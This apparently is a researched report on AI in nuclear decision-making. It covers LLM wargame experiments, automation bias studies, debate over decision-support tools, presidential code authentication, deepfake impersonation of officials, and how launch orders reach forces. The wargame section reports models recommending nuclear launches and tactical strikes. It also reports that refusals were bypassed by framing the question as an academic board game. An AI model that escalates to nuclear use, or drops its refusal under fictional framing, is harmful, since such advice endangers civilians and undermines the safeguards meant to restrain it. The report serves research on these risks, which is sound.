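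In one version, the model's country was certain to win without a nuclear launch. With English prompts, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 still recommended a launch in all 30 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 40 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. When Touchent gave Sonnet the same prompt in Japanese, its rate fell to zero. When he kept the English prompt but told Sonnet to write all its analysis in English, the rate rose to 93 per cent, compared with 37 per cent when he told it to write the analysis in Japanese.

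*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used the largest sample. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers put different real countries into each scenario and asked eight models to recommend a course of action, five times per prompt. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force.

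No model recommended nuclear use in more than 2 per cent of its escalation answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Part of that difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

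| Experiment | Models | Amount of data | Model's role | Most extreme results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | 5 | 14-turn games with 8 countries | Runs a country | Nuclear use in rare cases |
| Lamparth and colleagues | More than one | Two-move game with 21 actions | Stands in for human players | No nuclear options |
| Payne | 3 | 21 games, 329 turns | National leader | Tactical nuclear use in 95% of games |
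| Touchent | 9 | 30 runs for each model, scenario and language | Adviser | Launch in 0% to 100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | 8 | About 380,000 answers | Adviser | Nuclear use in under 2% of escalation answers |

### What a game can tell us about a crisis

GPT-5.2 was tested in all three of the 2026 experiments. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its games in Payne's experiment, recommended a launch in 93 to 100 per cent of runs in Touchent's, and recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of escalation answers in Jensen and colleagues'. These figures differ too much to all be accurate estimates of how likely the model is to recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis, and probably none of them is.

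Part of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. Payne's games had about 31 choices each, counting both sides, and a game counted towards the 95 per cent if it included even one nuclear strike. If each choice independently had a 9 per cent chance of being a strike, about 95 per cent of games would include one. Even a 2 per cent chance would lead to a strike in nearly half the games. Real choices in a game depend on each other, so this is only a rough comparison, but it shows that most games can include a strike even when few choices are strikes.

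The payoffs matter more. In Payne's game, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a side that gained enough territory won, so a model that conceded would normally lose ground. Touchent wrote in the game's prompt that the country's leadership expected the adviser to win, and included nothing about civilians, ethics or the consequences of a nuclear explosion. Recommending a launch was the best answer under those rules. Jensen and colleagues set no payoffs, and their models nearly always avoided nuclear use.

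The prompts also encouraged particular behavior. Payne described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks. One scenario included the line "this opportunity may not come again", which Claude cited as a reason to press its advantage. Such details make a game more realistic, since real leaders have personalities and sometimes believe an opportunity is about to pass. But they also make it hard to separate a model's own tendencies from its skill at playing the assigned role.

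Fictional framing can also remove safeguards. Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused when Touchent asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but answered once he presented the decision as a move in an academic board game. Military staff could bypass a refusal the same way, perhaps by accident, because planning exercises routinely use fictional countries and scenarios. Rivera and colleagues instead told their models that actions would have real consequences, and did not mention a simulation. The models still escalated, although it is uncertain whether they treated the statement as true.

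The lack of real stakes is a serious problem in wargames with human players, who know that nobody will die and may take risks they would never take in office. It is less clear that this matters for a language model, which would receive text in a real crisis too. Payne suggests that fear helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and that models may reason about nuclear war without it. If that is right, the lack of real stakes distorts the human results more than the model results. But the text in a real crisis would be very different from a two-page scenario. The reports would be longer and more contradictory, and it would be much less certain who was winning.

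When a model plays a leader, its choices take effect immediately, but when it advises one, people can reject its advice. Touchent's results show that the advisory role did not reliably make models cautious. Rivera and colleagues point out that the distinction could disappear in practice if busy officials carry out a model's proposals without much thought.

Comparisons within a single experiment are better evidence than the overall rates, because the rules and payoffs stay the same while one thing changes. The most reliable finding from such comparisons is that small changes in the question can change the advice. Changing the language did so in Touchent's experiment. In Jensen and colleagues' experiment, adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised DeepSeek's rate of nuclear threats and use by 8.3 percentage points and GPT-5.2's by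 4.2, but had no significant effect on five of the eight models. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland and found that all eight models escalated more when the scenario centred on coercion.

Even identical questions often get different answers. Models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts from Jensen and colleagues. On 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. If a model recommends a nuclear option one time in five, and two officers each ask it once, there is a 32 per cent chance that only one of them will get a nuclear recommendation. Neither would know unless they compared answers. Consistent models are not necessarily cautious, since Gemini gave the most consistent answers and also recommended nuclear use most often.

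From 2024 into 2026, the results have therefore remained sensitive to wording and differed widely between models. Nuclear strikes were rare in the early games, but their rate has not been stable across experiments. The higher numbers in Payne's games are weak evidence that newer models are more willing to use nuclear weapons, because the designs changed along with the models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since all of these experiments.

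### How people use AI advice

Experiments on people measure two opposite mistakes, both of which can cause deaths. Automation bias leads people to accept a machine's output without enough checking, while algorithm aversion leads them to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct information from the ship's combat system.

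In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the shape of its wings and tail. Participants then received a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a human analyst, and varied whether the adviser had finished its testing and training. Automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident.

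Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. They counted switching to wrong AI advice as automation bias and refusing to switch to correct advice as algorithm aversion. They analyzed only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to identify it themselves.

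The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9.0 per cent for the public. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right, so they understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it. In a statistical model limited to wrong advice, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. The two groups rejected right advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of trials. Some people may have rejected it because they were confident in their own answer, which the experiment can't distinguish from distrust of AI.

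Kahn and colleagues take the result as some evidence that military education helps. That is plausible, but the cadets and the public differed in other ways. The cadets took the test three years later, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar. They also scored 77 per cent in the practice rounds, while the public scored 52 per cent, barely better than guessing between two answers, and people who can't do a task have good reason to take advice. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but people were not randomly assigned to West Point, so other differences between the groups could still explain it.

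The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively, and it hardly mattered whether the adviser was a human or an AI. Giving weight to testing is sensible in aircraft recognition, but it could mislead an officer using a nuclear forecasting tool, which might have been tested on thousands of simulated crises and no real ones.

Other research gives reasons to expect more automation bias in a staff room. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. Checking a summary against 20 reports takes far more effort than looking at an aircraft again. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation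 was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Staff could therefore be less likely to catch the mistakes that a better model still makes.

None of this research comes very close to a real nuclear decision. The aircraft experiments set a time limit but did not measure how long people took, so they provide no evidence on whether AI advice saves time or cuts deliberation short. They tested individuals, while a warning goes to a conference of officers who can challenge each other. They also could not detect errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm. Kahn and colleagues suggest testing teams and experienced officers next. Jensen and colleagues want experiments on whether a model's tendencies change the decisions of the people who use it, which would connect the two kinds of research.

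### The case for and against decision support

Peters, who works on national security at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank, wants planners to use AI to understand escalation pathways, the sequences of moves and reactions that could turn a limited war into a nuclear one. He does not want it to choose targets or decide on a launch. In a war with China, the Pentagon would have to judge how far it could go without provoking a nuclear response. If China used a nuclear weapon first, a commander might need a response that would end the war without making it worse. Peters argues that a model could estimate the likely reactions to each option, and that planners could treat its estimates as one input among several. He thinks it would be irresponsible to refuse to use the model if it predicts those reactions better than people do.

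This argument is stronger than it may look. A president who rejects a model's forecast because nobody can validate it would still have to rely on the guesses of generals and diplomats, who have no track record in nuclear war either. With models, planners could also run thousands of simulated crises with different assumptions, as Payne proposes, and might discover a dangerous reaction that nobody had thought of. That would be useful even if the models' probabilities were wrong. Planners could do most of this work long before a crisis, when experts would have weeks to examine it.

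AI can bring large gains in speed in conventional operations. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. Commanders who have used such tools will probably expect similar gains in a nuclear crisis.

The weak point is the condition that the model predicts better than people do. Payne's games offer some direct evidence on this, because the models had to forecast each other's actions. They did fairly well in the open-ended games, where Claude's forecasts missed by an average of 85 points on a ladder that goes up to 1,000, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. But they failed at some of the most important moments. In one game, GPT-5.2 had held back for most of the game, so Gemini predicted a large conventional attack just before GPT-5.2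 chose an expanded nuclear campaign. Claude made a similar mistake when it was close to winning, interpreting its opponent's restraint as weakness.

Human analysts make this mistake too, and predicting another model is different from predicting Xi Jinping. But the example shows why good average accuracy is not enough. The president most needs a forecast when the adversary is about to do something it has never done before, which is when past behaviour is least useful. Published doctrine has the same limitation. When Jensen and colleagues let models propose their own answers in a small follow-up test, a quarter of the responses for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. A forecast based on that policy would do little to help a president judge whether China was about to abandon it.

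A number like 10 per cent can also look like a measurement when it is only an estimate. A general who gives that estimate can explain it, and the president can ask what would change it. A language model can also explain its estimate, but Lin (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that people generally cannot follow how an advanced machine-learning system reached its output. The model's explanation may therefore be convincing even if it isn't the real reason for the estimate.

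Lin, a security researcher at Stanford University, rejects both a general ban and general approval. He proposes six conditions that make a use of AI in the nuclear enterprise less risky:

- mistakes would have minor consequences
- companies are developing something similar for civilian use
- people have enough time to review the output
- they can compare it with a clear right answer
- the rest of the system can keep working without the AI
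- independent safeguards can limit the damage if it fails

Lin thinks a use makes more sense the more of these criteria it meets, but he does not add them up into a score, because they measure different things. Predictive maintenance, in which software identifies missile parts that are about to fail, does well. He rates recommending courses of action as much riskier, because mistakes could have far-reaching consequences and the output involves complex judgement with no clear right answer.

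Summaries do best of the three advisory jobs on these criteria. Businesses use them constantly, the original reports provide something close to a right answer to check them against, and staff can return to those reports if the software fails. The remaining problem is time, so the same tool could be reasonable in a week-long crisis but dangerous during a missile warning. Forecasts have civilian equivalents, and planners can leave plenty of time for review by making them in advance, but there is no usable right answer to check them against. Rankings have the same problem, and an error in one directly affects the president's choice.

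Lin also describes a system that would satisfy most promises of human control but provide very little. Software processes the satellite and radar data, assesses the attack and sends the national leader a confident recommendation. The leader makes the final decision but has only the information the software supplied. Lin believes an AI combining all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the simulated attack of November 1979 for a real one, although that depends on whether it also received the direct sensor feeds that exposed the error.

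The Pentagon does not seem to be rushing to bring AI into nuclear decisions. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although some work continues in areas such as the cybersecurity of nuclear communications. That leaves time to test advisory tools on conventional crises, where planners can compare forecasts with what happened. It would also be easy to require that a tool answer each question several times, with the wording varied, and show officers all the answers. The results from Jensen and colleagues suggest that these answers would often conflict.

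## Proving that an order comes from the president

A president who decides on a strike has to prove their identity to officers in a distant command centre, using a code on a small card. Neither the card nor the briefcase kept near the president everywhere they go can launch missiles, though people often confuse the two and think one of them can.

### The football and the biscuit

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes the briefcase, nicknamed the "football", as an aluminium-plated leather case weighing about 40 pounds. Military officers, usually majors or lieutenant commanders, take turns carrying it. It holds secure communications equipment and the "black book" of prepared strike options. The book was once a heavy set of war plans, but President Carter complained that it was too complicated for a quick decision. Planners reduced it to a list that one of President Clinton's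 military aides compared to a "Denny's breakfast menu".

The codes on the card, known as the "biscuit", are unique to the president, who reportedly carries it at all times, according to the latest version of *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces*, a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. Knight-Boyle describes a plastic card with a random code that a machine at the National Security Agency generates daily, and says the card can also be carried inside the football. Keeping it there makes it harder to mislay, but a president separated from the aide would then have neither the card nor the football.

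The code on the biscuit, the card the president carries, only identifies the president. Journalists often call these codes "the nuclear codes", but they can't unlock a weapon. The codes that unlock the missiles go out to the crews with the order.

In an attack, the Pentagon's National Military Command Center would normally call the president through the White House Military Office, which finds the president and connects him or her to a secure line. If the president wants to discuss strike options, the officer in charge of the command centre opens a formal "nuclear decision conference". General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he would join this conference to help authenticate the order and make sure the president was "fully informed".

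The identity check comes next. In the version journalists usually give, an officer reads out a short challenge, such as two letters, and the president answers with the matching letters from the card. The exact procedure is classified, so this description may be simplified or out of date. A challenge has an advantage over a fixed password because someone who overheard an old answer could not simply repeat it. Knight-Boyle estimates that the command centre could send the order to the forces within a minute of the president giving it.

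### What a correct code leaves open

A correct answer is strong evidence that the speaker is the president. Officers might also want to know whether the president means to give this particular order, whether the order is lawful, and whether it is based on true information, but they can't learn any of this from the code.

The card can prove that an order comes from the president even if the president is drunk, is acting under threat, has picked the wrong option from the list or has misunderstood what that option would do. Knight-Boyle mentions worries about the judgement of past presidents, including Richard Nixon's heavy drinking before his resignation and John F. Kennedy's use of strong painkillers.

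Officers can find out what the president means only by talking to him or her, and they have much more time for this when no attack is on the way. Robert Kehler, a former commander of STRATCOM, told Knight-Boyle that if a president had called without warning and asked for a strike, he would first have called his own operations centre to ask, "Why am I being awakened by the president asking about nuclear weapons?" He thinks that if the reason for the request is unclear, officers should ask the president for more information instead of saying no. With missiles in the air, the same questions could use up the time the president has to respond.

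Lawyers review the prepared options in advance and would review a new one more quickly during a crisis. But under the law of armed conflict, a strike must be necessary and proportionate, and must distinguish between military targets and civilians. Whether a strike is necessary depends on events that nobody could have known about when planners wrote the option.

Knight-Boyle writes that officers must refuse an illegal order. The Congressional Research Service thinks legal doubts would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. Both can be true, because an officer can have a duty to refuse and still be unlikely to do it. In April 2026 Larry Johnson, a retired CIA analyst, claimed that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had stopped President Trump from using the nuclear codes. IBTimes UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* notes that Newsweek found no corroborating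 evidence. Johnson's claim also implies that the chairman can veto a launch order, but the chairman has no such power.

A correct code also does not show that the warning behind an order was real. If Brzezinski had called Carter during the June 1980 alarm and Carter had ordered retaliation, the president's code would have been correct. Hays quotes the defence authorisation act for 2025, in which Congress declared that AI should not compromise "the validation of communication from command authorities". That would cover software that made it easier to fake an order, but not a fake report that persuaded the real president to give one.

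### Lost cards

The best-known lapses with the codes come from the Carter, Reagan and Clinton years, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

Carter supposedly sent his card to the dry cleaner's in a suit pocket. Knight-Boyle treats this as a rumour, and there seems to be no good reason to treat it as more.

The Reagan episode is better supported because it was part of a well-documented event. Reagan was separated from the aide carrying the football after a gunman shot him in March 1981. Hospital staff removed his clothes and threw them away with the card in a pocket. According to the account Knight-Boyle takes from *Smithsonian Magazine*, the FBI later recovered the card from a hospital bin.

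Clinton reportedly lost his card for months without anyone finding out. Versions of this story appear in books by Hugh Shelton, who was chairman of the Joint Chiefs at the end of Clinton's presidency, and Robert Patterson, an aide who carried the football. They put the loss in different years, so either at least one of them has the date wrong or they are describing separate incidents.

The Clinton story is also hard to reconcile with a code that changes every day. If the president had received a new card each morning, the loss of the old one could not have gone unnoticed for months. Either the codes changed less often in the 1990s, or the story has been exaggerated.

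These lapses were dangerous mainly because the president might have had to give an order and been unable to prove who he was. They would not have let a stranger start a war, because whoever found the card would also have had to reach the command centre over a line that its officers trusted, and then get through a conference with people who knew the president. A lost card therefore threatens positive control at least as much as negative control.

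### Whom an impostor could fool

Anyone with a few recordings of a person's voice can now use AI to make new speech in that voice. Presidents' voices are easy to copy because so much of their speech is public. The damage a fake could do depends on who would have to believe it.

| Impersonation | Secret code? | What else protects the target |
|---|---|---|
| The president, to the command centre | Yes, the biscuit | Secure lines, and other people on the conference who know the president |
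| An adviser, to the president | None in public descriptions | Staff who connect the secure conference; on an ordinary phone, mainly a familiar voice or number |
| A foreign leader, to the president or the command centre | Depends on the channel | Hotlines, embassies and interpreters; on an improvised call, mainly a voice or face |

An impostor who called the command centre with a perfect copy of the president's voice would still need the right answer from the card. This check matters most when a call comes in unexpectedly. When the command centre makes the call itself, through the White House Military Office, its officers already have good reason to think they have reached the right person.

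The president has less protection against a fake adviser. Military staff control who joins a formal conference, so it is difficult for an outsider to get in. But in a crisis that lasts for days, many conversations happen outside that conference, some on ordinary phones. Knight-Boyle notes that advisers could be unreachable when the emergency conference starts. The president might then listen to a caller who rang his or her mobile phone and claimed to be the missing defense secretary.

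Someone impersonating a foreign leader could do harm only by supplying false information, such as a threat or a promise, because neither the president nor the command centre would take orders from a foreign leader. The hotline between Washington and Moscow carries written messages instead of speech, so a cloned voice could not be used on it. Other pairs of countries have weaker arrangements. During the Mumbai attacks of November 2008, a caller claiming to be India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president with war, and Pakistan put its air force on alert, according to the Pakistani newspaper *Dawn*. India said that the minister had made no such call, so it may have been a hoax that worked without AI.

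A fake can also reach a government through the media. Fortune (2023) reported that an altered video on YouTube appeared to show President Biden announcing a nuclear attack on Russia. Intelligence agencies would not accept such a clip as real without checking it, but Shanahan expects that in a crisis adversaries will use fabricated statements by leaders and other tailored disinformation.

### What impostors achieved in 2025 and 2026

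Impostors have posed as White House staff, cabinet members and members of Congress since at least 2023, according to the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025). They send texts and AI-generated voice messages and almost immediately ask to move the conversation to an encrypted app. Some then offer a meeting with the president. Others ask for money, copies of passports or an introduction to someone the victim knows.

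In May 2025 someone impersonated Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. A month later, an impostor used the messaging app Signal to pose as Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, and left voice messages for at least two of them, according to Progreso Weekly's *Marco Rubio impersonator contacted officials using AI voice deepfakes*. The impostor also used AI to imitate Rubio's writing style. The likely aim was "access to information or accounts", according to a State Department cable reported by The Contrarian. An official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed.

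The choice of Signal is worrying because senior US officials had used the same app three months earlier to discuss airstrikes on Yemen, so a message there from a cabinet member would not have seemed strange.

Criminals in Singapore impersonated several leaders on one video call. The victim received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from the secretary to the cabinet, then joined a call with a fake prime minister, president, cabinet minister and foreign dignitaries. The call was supposedly about funding connected to the Strait of Hormuz. According to *Southeast Asia’s scammers’ new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026), the fake prime minister thanked the victim for attending, after which a fake lawyer took over and the victim lost S$4.9 million (US$3.8 million).

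In an analysis quoted by Caproasia, the police found signs that the criminals had recorded the videos in advance and broadcast all the speech through a single account. The victim saw several familiar people who seemed to agree with each other, but everything came from one source. Seeing several advisers on a video call is weak evidence if nobody has checked where each one is calling from.

In October 2026 Mexican authorities arrested a former treasurer of the state of Michoacán, members of the treasurer's family and a bodyguard. They are accused of using cloned voices to extort "substantial amounts of money", according to Jamaica Observer's *Mexico busts extortion network that used AI to clone VIP voices* (2026). Diario Amanecer's *Caen cinco por presunta red de extorsión que usaba IA* (2026) reports that the group posed as officials of the presidency and the Supreme Court and asked politicians,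 officials and businesspeople for money, jobs and contracts.

Deepfake attacks are now common. *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls* (Kobie, 2026) reports a Gartner survey in which 41 per cent of corporate security chiefs had faced one within a year, though not necessarily a successful one. The successful attacks in Singapore and Mexico involved money, and no public case shows an impostor changing a military decision. This is only mildly reassuring, because a government that had been fooled about a military matter would have strong reasons to keep it secret, and might not even know.

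### Secrets, voices and faces

The code on the biscuit shows that the speaker has something only the president should have, while a familiar voice shows only that the speaker sounds like the president.

Better AI makes it easier to imitate how a president looks and sounds, but it does not help anyone guess a random code. Four random letters have 456,976 possible combinations, and a thousand hours of the president's speeches would not help an AI narrow them down. Officials can also replace a stolen code, which they can't do with a copied voice.

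People can lose secrets or give them away. Some of the impostors in the FBI's warning asked victims for an authentication code that would link the impostor's device to the victim's contact list, so a fake voice can help someone obtain a secret. Aviad Mizrachi, whose company sells security software, told Fortune (2025) that one-time codes and similar methods were not designed for a world of instant voice clones. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the FBI's description supports him. The best defence is a firm rule that the president reads from the card only on a secure line and as part of the formal procedure.

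AI could also help to catch impostors. A detector of synthetic speech looks for traces left by voice-cloning software, while a biometric check compares a voice or face with stored recordings of the real person. Both have to keep up with impostors whose methods keep improving. The FBI warns that cloned voices can sound "nearly identical" to real ones. According to Prokerala's *AI deepfakes emerging as new threat to financial systems, warns Centre* (2026), India's Home Ministry said in June 2026 that criminals might use deepfakes to get past facial recognition and "liveness" tests, which are meant to confirm that a real person is in front of the camera. Seth's *When your voice is no longer proof* (2026) reports that India is also funding a project to detect voice deepfakes in real time, but gives no accuracy figures.

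A nuclear order would be an unusually hard test for such software. The president might be ill, frightened or shouting over aircraft noise. Some secure phones compress speech heavily and rebuild it at the other end, so a genuine voice could carry traces of synthesis. Engineers also have no recordings of a real nuclear order to test the software on.

A president under attack may have only minutes to respond, and every failed identity check uses up some of them. If the officers never accept the real president's identity, an authorised order won't be carried out. An adversary who expected this would also have less reason to fear retaliation. Designers can't solve the problem by making the check more lenient, because accepting an impostor could start a nuclear war.

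The table below uses invented numbers to show the effect of adding a voice check to a code check. The real president fails the code check 1 per cent of the time, because the card is missing or misread, and fails the voice check 3 per cent of the time. A good voice clone passes the voice check half the time, and a guessed code is correct once in a million tries. The errors are assumed to be independent.

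| What officers require | Real president rejected | Clone without the card accepted | Clone with a stolen card accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 1% | 0.0001% | 100% |
| Voice only | 3% | 50% | 50% |
| Both | 4% | 0.00005% | 50% |
| Either one | 0.03% | 50% | 100% |

Requiring both checks makes officers four times as likely to reject the real president. It only halves the risk from an impostor without the card, which was already one in a million. It helps much more against someone who has stolen the card, but the thief would also have to get onto a secure line. Accepting either check would let a president who had lost the card give an order, but officers would also accept orders from half of all good clones.

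A second attempt helps less with a voice check than with a code. A president who misreads a letter can usually correct it on the second try, but a voice check that fails because of a bad line will probably fail again. A voice check would therefore be more useful as a warning that prompts an officer to ask another question than as a test that can block an order.

The case for detectors is stronger for calls from advisers and foreign leaders, because these calls may have no code and often leave time to check. Simpler methods may still work better. IT Pro's *The FBI says hackers are using AI voice clones* describes how a Ferrari executive stopped a voice-cloning attack in 2024 by asking about a book. The FBI recommends calling back on a number obtained independently and agreeing on a secret word with family members. A president could do the same with a dozen senior advisers. Doing so with the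 leader of a hostile country that has no hotline to Washington would be much harder, because the two governments would have to agree on the secret before the crisis began.

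## Writing the order and getting it to the forces

Once officers have confirmed that they are talking to the president, they turn the spoken decision into an emergency action message (EAM), the short coded message that carries an order to nuclear forces. The National Military Command Center normally does this together with STRATCOM. *Loose Cannons* (Blair, 2020) calls the centre a "processing center" that sends the order directly to the people in charge of the missiles, submarines and bombers. Senior commanders get the message at the same time as the crews, so they cannot correct a mistake in it before the crews receive it.

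### From a decision to a message

The Joint Staff keeps its detailed procedures secret. Public accounts and the two-person rule suggest that the work goes roughly like this:

1. Officers match the president's words to an option in the strike plans.
2. They enter the option and the launch time in a fixed format.
3. They encode the message and add the codes that crews will need to check it and unlock the weapons.
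4. A second authorised person checks the result.
5. They release the message over several routes at once.

According to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, staff listen to the president's conference and may start preparing an order before the president has decided, based on where the discussion seems to be heading. Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons, allows half a minute for the president to state a choice and prove his or her identity, then about two minutes to format and send the order, twice as long as Knight-Boyle estimates. None of these figures is official. The Arms Control Association and Global Zero accounts both come from Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who co-founded Global Zero, so they do little to corroborate each other.

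Global Zero describes the order as half the length of a tweet, or about 140 characters. It contains the chosen option, the launch time, the unlock codes and the codes that show the order is genuine. The exact format and the codes are secret, but the Air Force reads coded messages aloud over shortwave radio, and hobbyists regularly hear them without knowing what they mean.

Minuteman launch centres used to hold the unlock code. According to an account quoted in a document from Princeton University, the Air Force removed it so that one member of a two-person crew could sleep on duty. After that, the crew would receive the code only in an EAM. This made an unauthorised launch harder, but a missing or garbled code in the message could now prevent an authorised launch.

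An article in War on the Rocks suggests that a president might authorise a strike together with a backup plan. Crews would receive several unlock codes, with instructions on when to launch and whether to wait for further authorisation. The military could order the later strikes without asking the president to authenticate again, on the assumption that those orders followed the president's guidance. Officers are more likely to get something wrong when an order has more conditions.

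### The routes to the crews

In the early 1950s the Air Force planned to alert its bomber bases over commercial telephone lines and long-range radio. The Air Force and Navy then built incompatible systems, each able to reach only its own service's forces (Larsen, 2019, *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*). Engineers have since added many more systems, partly because no single kind of radio works well in every situation.

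| Route | Main users | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land lines and undersea cables | Missile launch centres, air bases, command posts | Fast and hard to jam | An attacker can cut them or destroy the buildings they connect |
| Protected satellites | All nuclear forces | Wide coverage and resistance to jamming | Satellites and ground stations are targets |
| High-frequency (HF) radio | Bombers and other aircraft | Reaches beyond the horizon by bouncing off the upper atmosphere | Nuclear explosions can disturb the layer it bounces off |
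| Very-low-frequency (VLF) radio | Submarines, and missile crews as a backup | Penetrates some way into seawater | Slow, and needs very large transmitting antennas |
| Relay aircraft | Submarines, missile crews, other aircraft | Harder to find and hit than a building | Need fuel, runways and safe airspace |

The protected satellites are called Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF) satellites, and the first went into orbit in 2010. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says the Space Force is developing replacements. Hays notes that the military mostly uses the AEHF satellites for conventional operations. An enemy who attacked them to disrupt those operations could therefore also cut a nuclear link, perhaps without meaning to.

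Submarines are the hardest forces to reach. Seawater weakens radio waves, and it weakens high frequencies much faster than low ones. The depth at which a signal falls to about 37 per cent of its strength at the surface is roughly

δ = 503 / √(σf) metres

where σ is the conductivity of the water (about 4 siemens per metre for seawater) and f is the frequency in hertz. At 20,000 hertz, in the VLF band, this depth is about 1.8 metres. At 10 million hertz, in the HF band, it is only 8 centimetres. A submarine can pick up a powerful VLF signal on a wire floating some metres below the surface, but to use HF or a satellite it has to put an antenna above the water.

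Low-frequency radio has a low data rate. If a VLF channel carried 50 bits a second, a message of 140 characters at 5 bits each would take 14 seconds, and a one-megabyte photograph would take almost two days. The low data rate is a good reason to keep orders short, and it means a submarine's crew could not receive much explanation of why they were being told to fire.

Submarines on patrol normally don't reply to messages. A VLF transmitter needs an antenna far too large for a submarine, and a reply on a higher frequency could give away the submarine's position. The command centre therefore can't tell whether a submarine has received the order. Operators can repeat the message, but this helps little if the same jamming or damage blocks every attempt.

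Hays and Larsen also mention extremely-low-frequency (ELF) radio, which reaches deeper water. The US Navy closed its two ELF transmitters in 2004, so American orders probably no longer go this way.

### Backup command posts

The Pentagon's command centre is an obvious target, but several other places can also send an EAM. STRATCOM has its Global Operations Center in Nebraska. Raven Rock (Site R), in Pennsylvania, is an underground alternative to the Pentagon. Larsen also mentions mobile command centres on land, but little about them is public.

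Two types of aircraft provide further backups. The E-4B, a converted Boeing 747, can carry the president or defense secretary and their staff. The Air Force describes keeping one of its four E-4Bs on alert, so Cortino and Murphy's claim that one is always in the air is doubtful. The E-6B, a converted Boeing 707, relays orders to submarines by VLF, using a trailing wire antenna that can be kilometres long. It can also send launch commands to land-based missiles if their control centres fail.

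Two types of aircraft will soon take over the E-6B's two jobs. The E-130J will relay orders to submarines but won't control land-based missiles. In December 2025 the Air Force announced an event for companies interested in "Looking Glass-Next", a programme to replace the E-6B's other missions. Two types will cost more than one, but a fault that grounded one of them would no longer remove both backups.

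Hays warns that important parts of the NC3 system cluster around Washington and Colorado Springs, where one attack or natural disaster could damage several of them. Much of the equipment also dates from the Cold War, and the Congressional Budget Office estimates that maintaining and modernising NC3 will cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034.

### Why five routes may not be five chances

The following calculation is illustrative, and the real probabilities are secret. Suppose operators send an order by five independent routes, and each route has a 60 per cent chance of surviving an attack. The order fails to arrive only if all five fail, so its chance of getting through is

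1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99

Five mediocre routes together give a 99 per cent chance of delivery. If all five depend on one routing program that fails 5 per cent of the time, the chance falls to 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94 per cent. The risk of failure rises from 1 per cent to about 6 per cent, even though the routes themselves are no weaker.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several things meant to back each other up. Adding routes hardly helps because the routing program limits the chance of delivery, which would still be just under 95 per cent with ten routes.

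Routes can also fail together without sharing any equipment. Suppose half of all attacks are light and leave each route with a 90 per cent chance of surviving, while the other half are heavy and leave each with a 30 per cent chance. The average is still 60 per cent, but the order now gets through only about 92 per cent of the time, because a heavy attack lowers every route's chance of surviving at once.

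| Arrangement | Chance the order arrives |
|---|---|
| One route | 60% |
| Five independent routes | 99% |
| Five routes that share a routing program | 94% |
| Ten routes that share a routing program | 95% |
| Five routes, half of attacks light and half heavy | 92% |

The Air Force and Navy built incompatible systems in the 1950s, which was wasteful and made coordination difficult. By this logic, though, a fault in one system was unlikely to spread to the other. Modernisation that puts everything on one digital network could remove that protection.

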